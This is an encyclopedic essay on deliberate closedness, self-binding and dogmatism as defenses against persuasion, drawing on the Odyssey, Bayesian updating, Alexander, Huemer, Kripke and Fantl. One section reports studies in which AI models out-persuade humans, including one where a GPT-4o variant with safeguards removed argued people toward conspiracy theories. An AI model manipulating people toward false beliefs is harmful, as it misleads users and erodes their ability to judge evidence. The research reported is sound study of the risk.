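# Deliberate closedness and self-binding as defenses against persuasion

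## What deliberate closedness and self-binding are

Deliberate closedness is deciding in advance not to let certain kinds of arguments or sources change one's mind. In the related practice of self-binding, a person restricts their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. Both individuals and institutions use these practices to protect against persuasion. When a court keeps hearsay from a jury, for example, it does so no matter how convincing the hearsay might be.

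The standard illustration is an episode in the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has warned him, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to keep him there however much he begs. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but the crew keeps rowing.

Ulysses uses two devices. The wax keeps the rowers from hearing the song, so they have nothing to resist, though they also learn nothing from it. Ulysses hears the whole song and is fully persuaded to go to the Sirens, but the ropes hold him back. The social theorist Jon Elster built a general theory on cases like this. In *Ulysses Unbound*, he argues that people sometimes gain from having fewer options, as Ulysses does from the ropes, and sometimes from knowing less, as the rowers do from the wax.

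The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know "which Ulysses to trust". The man who gave the order that morning and the man straining at the ropes are both their captain. The crew side with the earlier one because he spoke before the song began and had a reason, Circe's warning. But Ulysses had no way to check that warning, so his defense against one persuader rested on believing another. Anyone who closes themselves off in advance is in a similar position, because their idea of the danger has to come from somewhere.

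### Four points at which a defender can close

In this report, a persuader is anyone, human or AI, who tries to change what another believes, values or does, and a defender is the person, group or institution the persuader targets. A defender can close itself off at four points.

The earliest point at which someone can block persuasion is contact with the persuader. A man who knows he has trouble resisting time-share presentations throws away the invitation, even though it offers a free lunch. Like the wax in the ears of Odysseus's crew, this defense only works if he can recognise the persuader before the persuasion starts.

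A person can also close off their beliefs. For example, a woman lets her brother-in-law explain his investment scheme over dinner. She follows the argument and can't find the flaw in it, but she keeps her opinion of the scheme because she decided beforehand that nothing he said at the table would change it. Nothing outside her own mind enforces that decision.

Self-binding limits what a person can do once persuaded. For example, a car buyer makes a rule of waiting a week before any large purchase and leaves his bank card with his wife. Even if he walks out of the showroom entirely convinced, he can't buy the car that day.

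The last point concerns later changes in a person's values. Someone who gave up meat at twenty on moral grounds asks her partner to treat any future change of heart as backsliding, whatever reasons she gives for it at the time. The car buyer expects to be glad of the delay once the excitement of the showroom has passed, and Ulysses expects to be glad of the ropes once he is past the island, but she may never be glad of her arrangement. Even if she thinks the matter through carefully at fifty and reaches a view she is content with, the arrangement treats that view as a mistake.

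### Persuasion, manipulation and the two kinds of defense

Persuasion here means any attempt to change someone's beliefs, values or conduct by communicating with them. It includes offering good reasons, but also manipulation, which philosophers usually place between rational persuasion and coercion and have struggled to define.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with a man, Irving, who has failed to give a woman, Tonya, convincing reasons to do what he wants. He can still charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgment. One family of theories holds that such tactics bypass reason, often by staying hidden, although everyone notices nagging. A second treats manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a skewed pattern of attention. This describes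 Iago's treatment of Othello well but fits peer pressure badly. A third treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which accounts for peer pressure but not for Iago. Some philosophers settle for defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" and accept that the two may have little in common.

The difference between trickery and pressure matters when choosing a defense. Trickery changes what people believe without their noticing, so they may never act on a resolution to watch out for it, but a rule to wait a week before buying still applies. Pressure can work without changing beliefs. A teenager who is sure that smoking is a bad idea can still light a cigarette because his friends are watching, and closing his mind to their arguments would not have helped him.

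Most deliberate closedness blocks honest argument as well as manipulation. For example, the wax that kept Odysseus's crew from hearing the Sirens would also have kept them from hearing a warning about rocks ahead.

Self-binding is also called precommitment. Elster uses the two words for a single concept in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book, and he first tried to characterise it in a 1979 essay. In *Ulysses' will*, the philosopher Fabio Paglieri argues that controlling one's future behavior through external constraints is a form of self-control but not willpower, so Ulysses shows no willpower at the mast.

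Closedness and self-binding can occur together, but a person can use either one alone. The car buyer has bound himself, though his mind is still fully open to the salesman. The woman at dinner has closed her mind without binding herself, so she could drop her resolution during the meal.

### Closedness, stubbornness and distrust

The philosopher Heather Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, defines closed-mindedness as "an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options". On this definition, someone who ignores an irrelevant claim is not closed-minded. She considers closed-mindedness a vice in ordinary conditions but argues that it becomes a virtue in what she calls epistemically hostile environments. One of her models for such an environment is Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

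Battaly's definition is wider than deliberate closedness in one respect, because it includes people who are unable to engage. One example in Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017) is a man whose indoctrination has left him oblivious to the evidence that poor people work hard, though he would willingly consider it if he could see it. He didn't choose to be closed, so his closedness is not deliberate. The definition is narrower in another respect, because it concerns engaging with an option, and a person can engage at length with no intention of changing their mind. Battaly is inclined to call that charity or civility rather than open-mindedness. Here it counts as closedness, because a persuader cares about whether the defender's mind can change.

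Plain stubbornness looks like deliberate closedness from outside. Donald, the central character of the Cardiff post, believes that poor Americans are lazy. He scrolls past articles that argue otherwise because they strike him as silly, not because he planned to. A deliberately closed person expects some of the arguments to seem good and has decided to refuse them anyway. They can also say in advance which arguments the refusal covers, which Donald could not.

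Distrust of a single source is also different from deliberate closedness. Someone who ignores a salesman because he has lied before is judging evidence in the ordinary way, and would listen to the same claim from a neighbor. Basic probability theory makes this difference precise.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule describes how evidence ought to change a degree of belief. The probability of a claim before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

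posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. After a positive result, the odds are 3:4, and the probability that the patient is sick is 3/7, or about 43%. The word "likelihood" can be misleading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls this choice of terminology "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". It means the probability of the evidence given the claim, not the probability of the claim given the evidence.

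The same calculation works for an argument as for a test. A defender gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a persuader can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A convincing case is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one should move the defender from 20% to 43%. If a second persuader with the same record independently makes a convincing case too, the ratios multiply to 9, the odds become 9:4, and the probability rises to about 69%. (A second argument from the first persuader would normally add less, because it isn't independent of the first.) But if the persuader improves and can make a convincing case for 90% of false claims as well, the ratio falls to 1, and the defender should stay at 20% however convincing the case feels.

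Someone who distrusts a source still does the calculation, but judges that the source's likelihood ratio is close to 1. A better track record would change that judgment. Deliberate closedness is a decision not to do the calculation for a whole class of arguments, whatever the ratio seems to be in a particular case. Sometimes the calculation itself supports this decision, as in epistemic learned helplessness, where a person declines to update on arguments because they have learned that they cannot tell good ones from bad.

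### Peirce's method of tenacity

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the strategy in his 1877 essay "The Fixation of Belief". Peirce thought that people inquire to get rid of doubt, which is uncomfortable. If so, they could simply pick an answer and hold on to it, which he called the method of tenacity. Its follower keeps repeating the chosen answer, dwells on whatever favors it, and practices "learning to turn with contempt and hatred from anything that might disturb it", as quoted in Indiana University's *Knowledge of Education*. One of Peirce's examples is avoiding a newspaper in case it changes one's opinion. This prevents contact with opposing views, while the rest of the method acts on the belief itself.

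Peirce granted that tenacious people show great decision of character and waste no time making up their minds. His main objection was that tenacity would not last, rather than that it leads to false beliefs. He thought "the social impulse" was against it. The tenacious man keeps meeting people who think differently, and when it occurs to him in some calmer moment that their opinions may be as good as his own, his doubt returns.

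This claim about what happens to people holds only under certain conditions. The man has to keep meeting people who disagree with him, unlike a hermit or a member of a group in which everyone holds the same view. (Peirce's next step was a method of authority, in which an institution fixes belief for a whole community.) He also has to regard others' opinions as worth about as much as his own. A defender who has a reason to discount them, for instance because they all listened to the same persuader, can answer the doubt in a way that Peirce's man can't. So the objection is strong against someone who clings to every belief while living in a mixed society, but much weaker against someone who closes off a single subject for a stated reason.

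### Why the question matters now, and the case that people are closed enough already

Defenders have always faced persuaders more skilled than themselves, but such persuaders used to be scarce and their time expensive. AI systems have changed this, and they now out-persuade expert humans in text conversation, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that technical problems in training make it plausible that highly persuasive systems will not be reliably truthful. In the example above, such a system would be a persuader whose likelihood ratio is moving toward 1.

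The best-known doubter is the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and set out his case around the start of 2024 in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mercier argues from evolution that communication survives only if senders and receivers both benefit on average. If listeners had been easy to exploit, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a helpful pointing finger. Humans can accept far more information because they check it, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People ask whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent, well disposed and likely to suffer for being wrong.

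Mercier argues that people change their minds when they should. Given a sound argument for the right answer to a tricky logic problem, most people drop a wrong answer they had felt sure of. Mass persuasion, by contrast, mostly fails. Mercier says that fake news makes up at most 2 or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that the people who consume it are overwhelmingly those who already agreed with it. He thinks people more often err by rejecting what is true than by accepting what is false. Vaccine refusers, for example, have heard the correct account and rejected it. If he is right, a policy of deliberate closedness adds resistance to persuasion in people who already tend to resist it.

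Mercier was not worried about AI, though he said that language models were outside his expertise. He argued that attention limits persuasion, since even a brilliant argument persuades nobody if nobody reads it. He granted that a philosopher who could talk to each reader individually would be far more persuasive than the same philosopher's book, but he doubted that anyone could do this at scale, because people don't have the time. That doubt now looks wrong, because chatbots hold individual conversations with enormous numbers of people who choose to use them. His point about attention is still a partial objection to experiments, because their participants have already agreed to sit and talk.

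Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts Mercier's account of how vigilance works but argues that AI gives it less informative cues. Fluency and confidence carry some information when they come from a human speaker, whose reputation suffers over time if they are wrong. Developers train models toward output that people like, which yields the same fluency and confidence without that risk. Vigilance still relies on these cues, though they no longer carry much information. Kubsch's paper is a theoretical argument, and he says nobody has yet tested the part about vigilance as a measured disposition, least of all where an AI is confidently wrong. Mercier could also reply that people ultimately go by who vouches for a claim, and that newspapers and institutions can still do that.

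Wiblin and Mercier disagree about whether the ordinary filter still works, but they disagree less about what people will do if it stops working. Wiblin suggested that people who notice they can be tricked at will, and who have no source they trust, will stop changing their minds rather than start believing everything, and Mercier agreed. This closedness would arise without anyone planning it and would shut out true claims along with false ones.

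## Refusing to update on arguments one cannot check

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how he came to distrust his own sense of being convinced. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient Near Eastern history, and it seemed so plainly right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had fallen for it. He read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and was convinced again, and this went on for several more rounds.

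Alexander stopped believing the first crackpot after he read others. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another as the result of a change in the Earth's orbit, and others cited a lost Ice Age civilization or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the field, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now offers him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was nothing like the textbook version, he will agree that it makes complete sense and still refuse to change his mind.

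His reasoning has a gap. Four incompatible theories convinced him, so at least three of them were false. This shows that false theories can easily convince him, but not how much more easily a true one would. The sample is also skewed, because he met only the false theories that were argued well enough to be published. Still, anyone deciding whether to believe another book of this kind faces theories that passed the same filter, so the sample is roughly the right one for that decision.

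### How much a convincing case is worth

Suppose a reader gives a revisionist theory a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1:19. Suppose also that skilled authors can make a convincing case for 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. After reading a convincing case, the reader's odds should be 1.5:19, or about 7.3%. It would take eight such cases, all independent, to raise the probability above 50%. If authors can make a convincing case for false theories as often as for true ones, the ratio is 1 and reading one shouldn't change the reader's odds.

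Alexander has the last case in mind when he calls ignoring the argument "the correct Bayesian action". He overstates it a little when he also says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, because a ratio of 1 leaves the reader at 5%, not at zero.

But his policy doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly 1. If it is 1.5, a reader who ignores the book ends up about two percentage points too low. A reader who trusts the feeling of being convinced might jump to 90%, a much larger error. The practical case for helplessness is that people who can't judge an argument are also bad at giving it a small weight, so it is safer for them to give it none.

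A reader who ignores convincing arguments for a theory also has to ignore unconvincing ones. With the same numbers, authors fail to make a convincing case for 10% of true theories and 40% of false ones, so an unconvincing case has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and should lower the reader's probability from 5% to about 1.3%. Someone who treats unconvincing arguments for a theory as evidence against it, but refuses to treat convincing ones as evidence for it, will come to doubt the theory more whether or not it is true.

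Experiments give some idea of how close to 1 the ratio can get. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A participant who noticed only that the AI had changed their belief would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the change was toward the truth.

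Very large shifts were more informative. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a ratio of about 2.3. The researchers noticed this difference only after the fact. Participants' ratings of the arguments and the AI were no help. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than those against them, and the two versions of the AI as about equally unbiased.

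In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them to one of two options. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, participants chose its answer 88.6% of the time if it was right and 45.7% if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. With human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4. Claude was more persuasive in both cases but had the lower ratio. Both ratios overstate how informative the persuaders were, because participants already knew some of the answers. Someone who ignored the persuader and got 70% of the questions right would agree with it 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.3.

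### The clever arguer

A persuader can mislead without lying by presenting only the true information that favors the conclusion he wants drawn. Such information is called filtered evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him withhold information. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who takes each fact at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer likes, if the arguer has enough signs to choose from.

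Yudkowsky's solution is that the buyer should update on the arguer's having chosen to mention the stamp, as well as on the stamp. He illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favored side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided what to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

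| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and reported how they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Wanted to suggest heads, and would name three heads whenever there were at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last row, the listener learns that the other seven flips were tails, although the speaker never mentioned them. Silence can be informative in other settings too. Suppose four in five used cars of some model have never been in an accident, and a seller who can't lie mentions a clean record 95% of the time when the car has one. If he talks about the tires and upholstery but doesn't mention accidents, the odds of a clean record fall from 4:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%.

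In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky describes how the buyer's probability should change during the sales talk. It starts at 50% and rises with each point the arguer makes. When the arguer says "Therefore" and stops, it drops sharply, because the buyer learns that the arguer has no more points to make. The final probability should depend on how the arguer's whole case compares with the one he could have made if the box were empty.

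Ordinary listeners seem to do something like this. Psychologists have found that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less, which they call the weak evidence effect. For example, if a landlord's best selling point is the doorbell, a renter may infer that the apartment probably has nothing better to offer. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) predicted that weak arguments backfire only if listeners think the speaker is trying to persuade them and would lead with the strongest evidence. They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, and a model of listeners who reason about the speaker's aims fitted the results better than the alternatives.

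All of this requires knowing what a strong case would contain. A car buyer knows to expect something about accidents. Alexander, reading Velikovsky, didn't know which inscriptions or pottery a sound revision of ancient history would have to explain, so he couldn't notice that they were missing. An opponent can supply what the first arguer left out, which is the theory behind having a prosecution and a defense. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but much less good when a problem has many sides. Hearing both sides didn't help Alexander, who read several rounds of argument and agreed with whichever side he had read last.

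Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to think the speaker is hiding others, so the argument still counts. His advice to be wary applies to someone hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

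### Huemer's case for deferring to experts

Someone who refuses an argument still has to decide what to believe. Alexander's answer was to trust the professors, and the philosopher Michael Huemer had already made a general case for deferring to experts in *Is critical thinking epistemically responsible?* (2005). Huemer considers an ordinary person who takes an interest in a public controversy such as gun control or creationism. They could adopt the view of most experts, which he calls credulity. They could suspend judgment straight away, which he calls skepticism. Or they could assess the arguments themselves and give no weight to who endorses them, which is how he defines critical thinking. Huemer argues that critical thinking, though textbooks recommend it, is hardly ever the best of the three.

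He compares the choice to having two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you can use only one, you should use the more accurate one, even if the other is your own eyes. When the experts agree, someone who thinks the matter through for themselves will either reach the same view and gain nothing, reach a different view and probably be wrong, or stay undecided and miss a view that is probably true. When the experts disagree, people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question, so an amateur's conclusion isn't very reliable either.

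Huemer also poses a puzzle for professors who tell students to think for themselves. In his example, a sincere undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course studies metaethics and announces that non-cognitivism is correct (roughly, that moral statements don't express beliefs that could be true or false). Hardly any professor would adopt the view on the student's word. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professor, it is hard to see why the student should rely on it.

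An obvious objection is that a person can consult the experts and also look at the arguments. Huemer's two devices show how much this adds. Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time and the reader 60%, their errors are independent, and the question starts out even. If the reader agrees with the experts, the probability that the experts are right rises to 86%. If the reader disagrees, it falls to 73%. The reader's own assessment therefore changes how confident to be in the experts' answer, but never which answer to favor. Huemer replies that the gain is small and that people give their own impressions too much weight, so they would do better not to try. The same worry makes it sensible to ignore a ratio of 1.5.

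The replies to Huemer mostly dispute his description of critical thinking. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility*, a 2013 conference paper, objects that critical thinkers don't reject all reliance on authority, and that Huemer's notion of responsibility is too individualistic. Vaidya (2013) argues that people have to examine whether, when and how critical thinking is responsible, which is itself critical thinking. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable credulity already involves critical thinking, so if reasonable credulity is responsible, critical thinking must be too.

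Ritola's reply seems the most damaging, because somebody has to work out who the experts are, whether they agree, and whether the question falls within their subject. But much of Huemer's advice still holds, because choosing an expert is often easier than answering the question. For example, a patient who can't diagnose an illness can still find out whether a doctor has a license.

Huemer allows exceptions. You have to think for yourself about questions on which no expert has published an opinion, such as whether you should leave your job. He also accepts that an amateur may do better than experts who are biased or haven't seriously tried to assess the arguments. But the amateur needs some reason to think that ordinary people are less prone to these faults than the experts are. Pointing out that experts can be biased isn't enough, because nearly every crackpot theory comes with an explanation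 of why professors won't accept it.

### Where the strategy fails

Someone who refuses to update keeps the beliefs they already had, so the policy is only as good as those beliefs. Alexander thinks most people sensibly refuse to let anyone talk them into anything that sounds "weird", but he notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. A woman who grew up among astrologers and strictly follows his policy will keep believing in astrology.

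Deferring to respectable opinion has the same weakness. One of Alexander's commenters, a law student researching the history of eugenics, found that advocates of compulsory sterilization had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law with a single dissent, from Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons. An ordinary American who deferred to the most distinguished judges of the day would have wrongly accepted compulsory sterilization.

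Medicine is a more encouraging case. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors ignore a new study, however plausible, until further studies and meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) support it, and institutions exist to do this checking. A doctor who refuses to act on a clever paper about an obscure metabolic pathway will still hear about it in a few years if it holds up. The astrologer's daughter has no such help, because nobody in her circle is checking the default for her.

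Sometimes two respectable authorities disagree. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander describes trying to decide whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual distress, is specific to certain cultures. An article in Slate said it was and cited five studies, while an article in Vox said it wasn't and cited about five. Each accused the other side of repeating an old sexist mistake. "Trust the experts" doesn't help a reader choose between them, and Alexander suspects that people who try to apply it will end up confirming what they already thought. Huemer would recommend suspending judgment, but that isn't much use to someone who has to decide about treatment.

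Alexander answers that people need practice at weighing evidence, and that they can best get it on questions where experts already agree, because there they can check their result. This is surprising, since he also wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, and his reasons are partly personal. As a teenager he spent about five years believing in a lost civilization like Atlantis. The skeptics he consulted said that there was no evidence for it and that believers were stupid or racist, but he had learned to scuba dive and had seen what looked like underwater pyramids. He gave up the theory after learning how natural processes produce artificial-looking rocks and noticing that the Atlantis books contradicted one another. He still resents the skeptics who could have explained this but chose to mock him.

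The two essays are easier to reconcile if the advice depends on who is following it. A reader who can't assess arguments about the Bronze Age may be right to ignore them. But if people who speak for the mainstream view ignore them too, that reader will hear detailed explanations only from crackpots.

The policy can also spread beyond the cases it was meant for. Alexander says he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but his reasons for the policy don't limit it to those arguments. *Why You Should Never Update Your Beliefs*, a tongue-in-cheek blog post, combines Alexander's argument with Huemer's and adds that writers and algorithms select arguments for persuasiveness, and that your friends probably got their opinions from the same few sources. It recommends disagreeing with ideas even if you have no arguments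 against them. The post disowns its title at the end, but most of its premises are true.

A persuader who is good at every subject makes the boundary harder to defend. Alexander could confine his helplessness to ancient history partly because Velikovsky wrote about ancient history. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if highly persuasive but unreliable AI arguments become common, they will undermine people's justification for beliefs formed through argument in general. A person who responded by distrusting all arguments would also have to distrust the argument for doing so, as well as Alexander's essay, which is itself skilled persuasive writing.

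Requiring separate evidence of gullibility for each field or kind of persuader limits the policy. Alexander had such evidence for ancient history, because books that contradicted each other had all convinced him. He had none for subjects where he could test an argument or had often seen how his judgments turned out.

Alexander doesn't want everyone to adopt his policy, even where it makes sense for most people, and he is glad that some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and make that possibility well known enough for everyone else to consider it. His remark about terrorists rests on a report that many of them were well-off, college-educated people and often engineers. His explanation, that they had never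 before suffered for believing a clever argument, is a guess.

Most people, having stopped listening to the arguments themselves, would therefore learn of a mistake in their defaults through a change in what respectable people take seriously. That requires some respectable people to keep listening. If archaeology professors adopted Alexander's policy toward arguments about the Bronze Age, nobody would be left to correct the account he relies on.

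## Whether it is rational to plan to ignore counterevidence

Alexander ignores arguments about the Bronze Age because he can't tell good ones from bad. Other people close their minds because they already know the answer. In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a hard-to-fault argument that anyone who knows something should resolve never to change their mind about it.

### Kripke's paradox and Harman's reply

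Suppose a man knows that his wedding, forty years ago, fell on a Tuesday. Applied to him, Kripke's argument, which *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) reproduces premise by premise, runs like this:

1. If someone knows one thing, knows that a second thing follows from it, and concludes the second on that basis, then they know the second thing too. (Philosophers call this closure.)
2. If the wedding fell on a Tuesday, any evidence that it didn't is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
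3. The man knows that the wedding fell on a Tuesday, and he knows step 2.
4. So he knows that any evidence against a Tuesday wedding is misleading.
5. If someone knows that a kind of action will have a certain result, and wants above all to avoid that result, they should resolve now not to act in that way.
6. Accepting evidence against a Tuesday wedding would cost the man a true belief, which is what he most wants to avoid. So he should resolve not to let any such evidence influence him.

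The argument for planning to ignore counterevidence reaches a conclusion that looks absurd, even though each step looks harmless. A man may remember that his wedding was not on a Wednesday. But if the registry office wrote to say that it was, and his wife's diary agreed, he ought to wonder whether he had misremembered.

Gilbert Harman published the paradox in 1973, along with what became the standard reply, which is that people can lose knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* quotes him as writing that "getting that further evidence can change what I know". Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* puts the reply in terms of probability. Knowing something takes high confidence but not certainty; say that it takes 95%. If the man is 96% sure of Tuesday, his odds are 24:1. A letter that is twice as likely to arrive if he is wrong as if he is right cuts them to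 12:1, or about 92%. He then no longer knows that the wedding fell on a Tuesday, or that the letter is misleading, so he has no excuse for ignoring it.

Kripke pointed out that Harman's reply applies only after the man has read the letter. Kripke was talking about a resolution the man makes today, while he still has his knowledge and no letter has come. Beddor distinguishes two such resolutions. The man could resolve to disregard the letter if he gets it, or to make sure he never sees it, perhaps by asking his wife to burn anything from the registry office. Harman's reply explains why the man can't ignore a letter he has read, but not why he shouldn't have his wife burn it unread.

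Maria Lasonen-Aarnio found another gap, which concerns weak evidence. If the man starts out 99% sure, the same letter lowers his confidence only to 98%. He still knows that the wedding fell on a Tuesday, so by Kripke's reasoning he also knows that the letter is misleading. Yet he surely ought to become a little less confident. Entitlement is Lasonen-Aarnio's name for the principle that people may disregard evidence they know is misleading. She argues that anyone who adopts Harman's reply must either give up Entitlement, which sounds almost undeniable, or accept dogmatism.

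Beddor gives up Entitlement. If knowledge leaves room for error, the man should respond to that small chance of error even while he knows. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, tries to keep Entitlement by denying step 4. Elena, a student, knows she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher told her. She also realizes that she couldn't reasonably dismiss a trustworthy friend's report that the teacher had canceled it. So she isn't in a position to know that all counterevidence would be misleading. That seems realistic, but it also seems to conflict with closure, since step 4 appears to follow from things Elena knows.

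*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead defends the conclusion for a person who cares only about avoiding error on the question at hand. The paper distinguishes what people should do given the facts from what they should do given what they can tell. Given the facts, a dying woman should drink from a cup that happens to contain the cure, even if she has no idea what is in it. It sounds less strange that the man should ignore the letter in the same sense. But someone guarding against persuasion has to decide using what he can tell. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* makes the related point that people respond to evidence according to what they think they know, which may be false.

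### Fantl's defense of the closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts both Entitlement and dogmatism, and argued for them in his 2018 book, *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He defines an open-minded person as someone willing to become less confident if, after spending time with an argument, they find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, sums up his case against always being open-minded in three steps. First, a person can know a controversial claim even when faced with an argument against it that they can't fault. Second, people should do whatever their knowledge gives them decisive reason to do. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should refuse to drink it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is, in ordinary situations, a decisive reason not to be moved by it. So someone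 who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone should not be open-minded toward arguments that he acted under orders.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Fantl models that step on Zeno's ancient argument that nothing moves. Few people can find the mistake in Zeno's argument, but nobody accepts its conclusion. Fantl extends this to disputed questions such as vaccination and the existence of God. He adds that amateurs can have less reason than experts to give up a belief when they can't answer an argument against it. Amateurs should expect clever arguments to stump them, so being stumped is weak evidence that they are wrong.

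People who are bad at spotting flaws in arguments have less reason to change their minds when they find none. Suppose an amateur and an expert are each 95% sure that an argument's conclusion is false. Neither would find a flaw in a sound argument, but the amateur would also miss the flaws in 95% of misleading arguments, while the expert would miss them in only 10%. If neither finds a flaw, the likelihood ratio in favor of the conclusion is 1/0.95 for the amateur, who stays about 95% sure that it is false, and 10 for the expert, whose confidence falls to 66%.

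The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects that if an expert who found no flaw in an argument would have to become less confident, the amateur should too, and shouldn't stay confident just because he hasn't studied the subject. Fantl answers that the amateur can reasonably presume that an expert would find the flaw. If he learns that an expert tried and failed, he has new evidence and may lose his knowledge. This reply also partly answers a case in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in which a novice stays sure of a claim while watching an expert abandon it.

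A more damaging objection from the same review is that an amateur who is bad at judging arguments in some field is also bad at judging the ones that first convinced him. In the calculation above, his being an amateur explains why he stays at 95%, but not how he got there. The reviewer thinks trust in experts is the real justification, so someone who can't fault a logician's attack on the law of non-contradiction can keep believing the law because most logicians do. Fantl replies to a similar worry from Ballantyne that a claim can be obvious, and that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong. This reply is convincing for claims about cruelty, but much less so for claims about who shot Kennedy.

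Ballantyne also doubts the definition of open-mindedness and suggests that being willing to keep thinking may be enough. Fantl offers the comparison of a man who is asked whether he would rob a bank if the guard was unarmed and the vault was open, and who says he'd have to see how many customers were around. That man is willing to rob a bank. Someone could also study Zeno's argument for a lifetime with no intention of ever doubting that things move.

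People may apply Fantl's advice to things they only think they know. He accepts this, but says that any true conditional has the same problem. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, and someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty can still kill somebody. But instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded because of such mistakes. A true rule can be a bad one to follow if people often misjudge whether it applies and the mistakes do serious harm. The review adds that Fantl's principle would have people change the channel before a panel of historians can testify against what they know, and calls this "ostrich epistemology".

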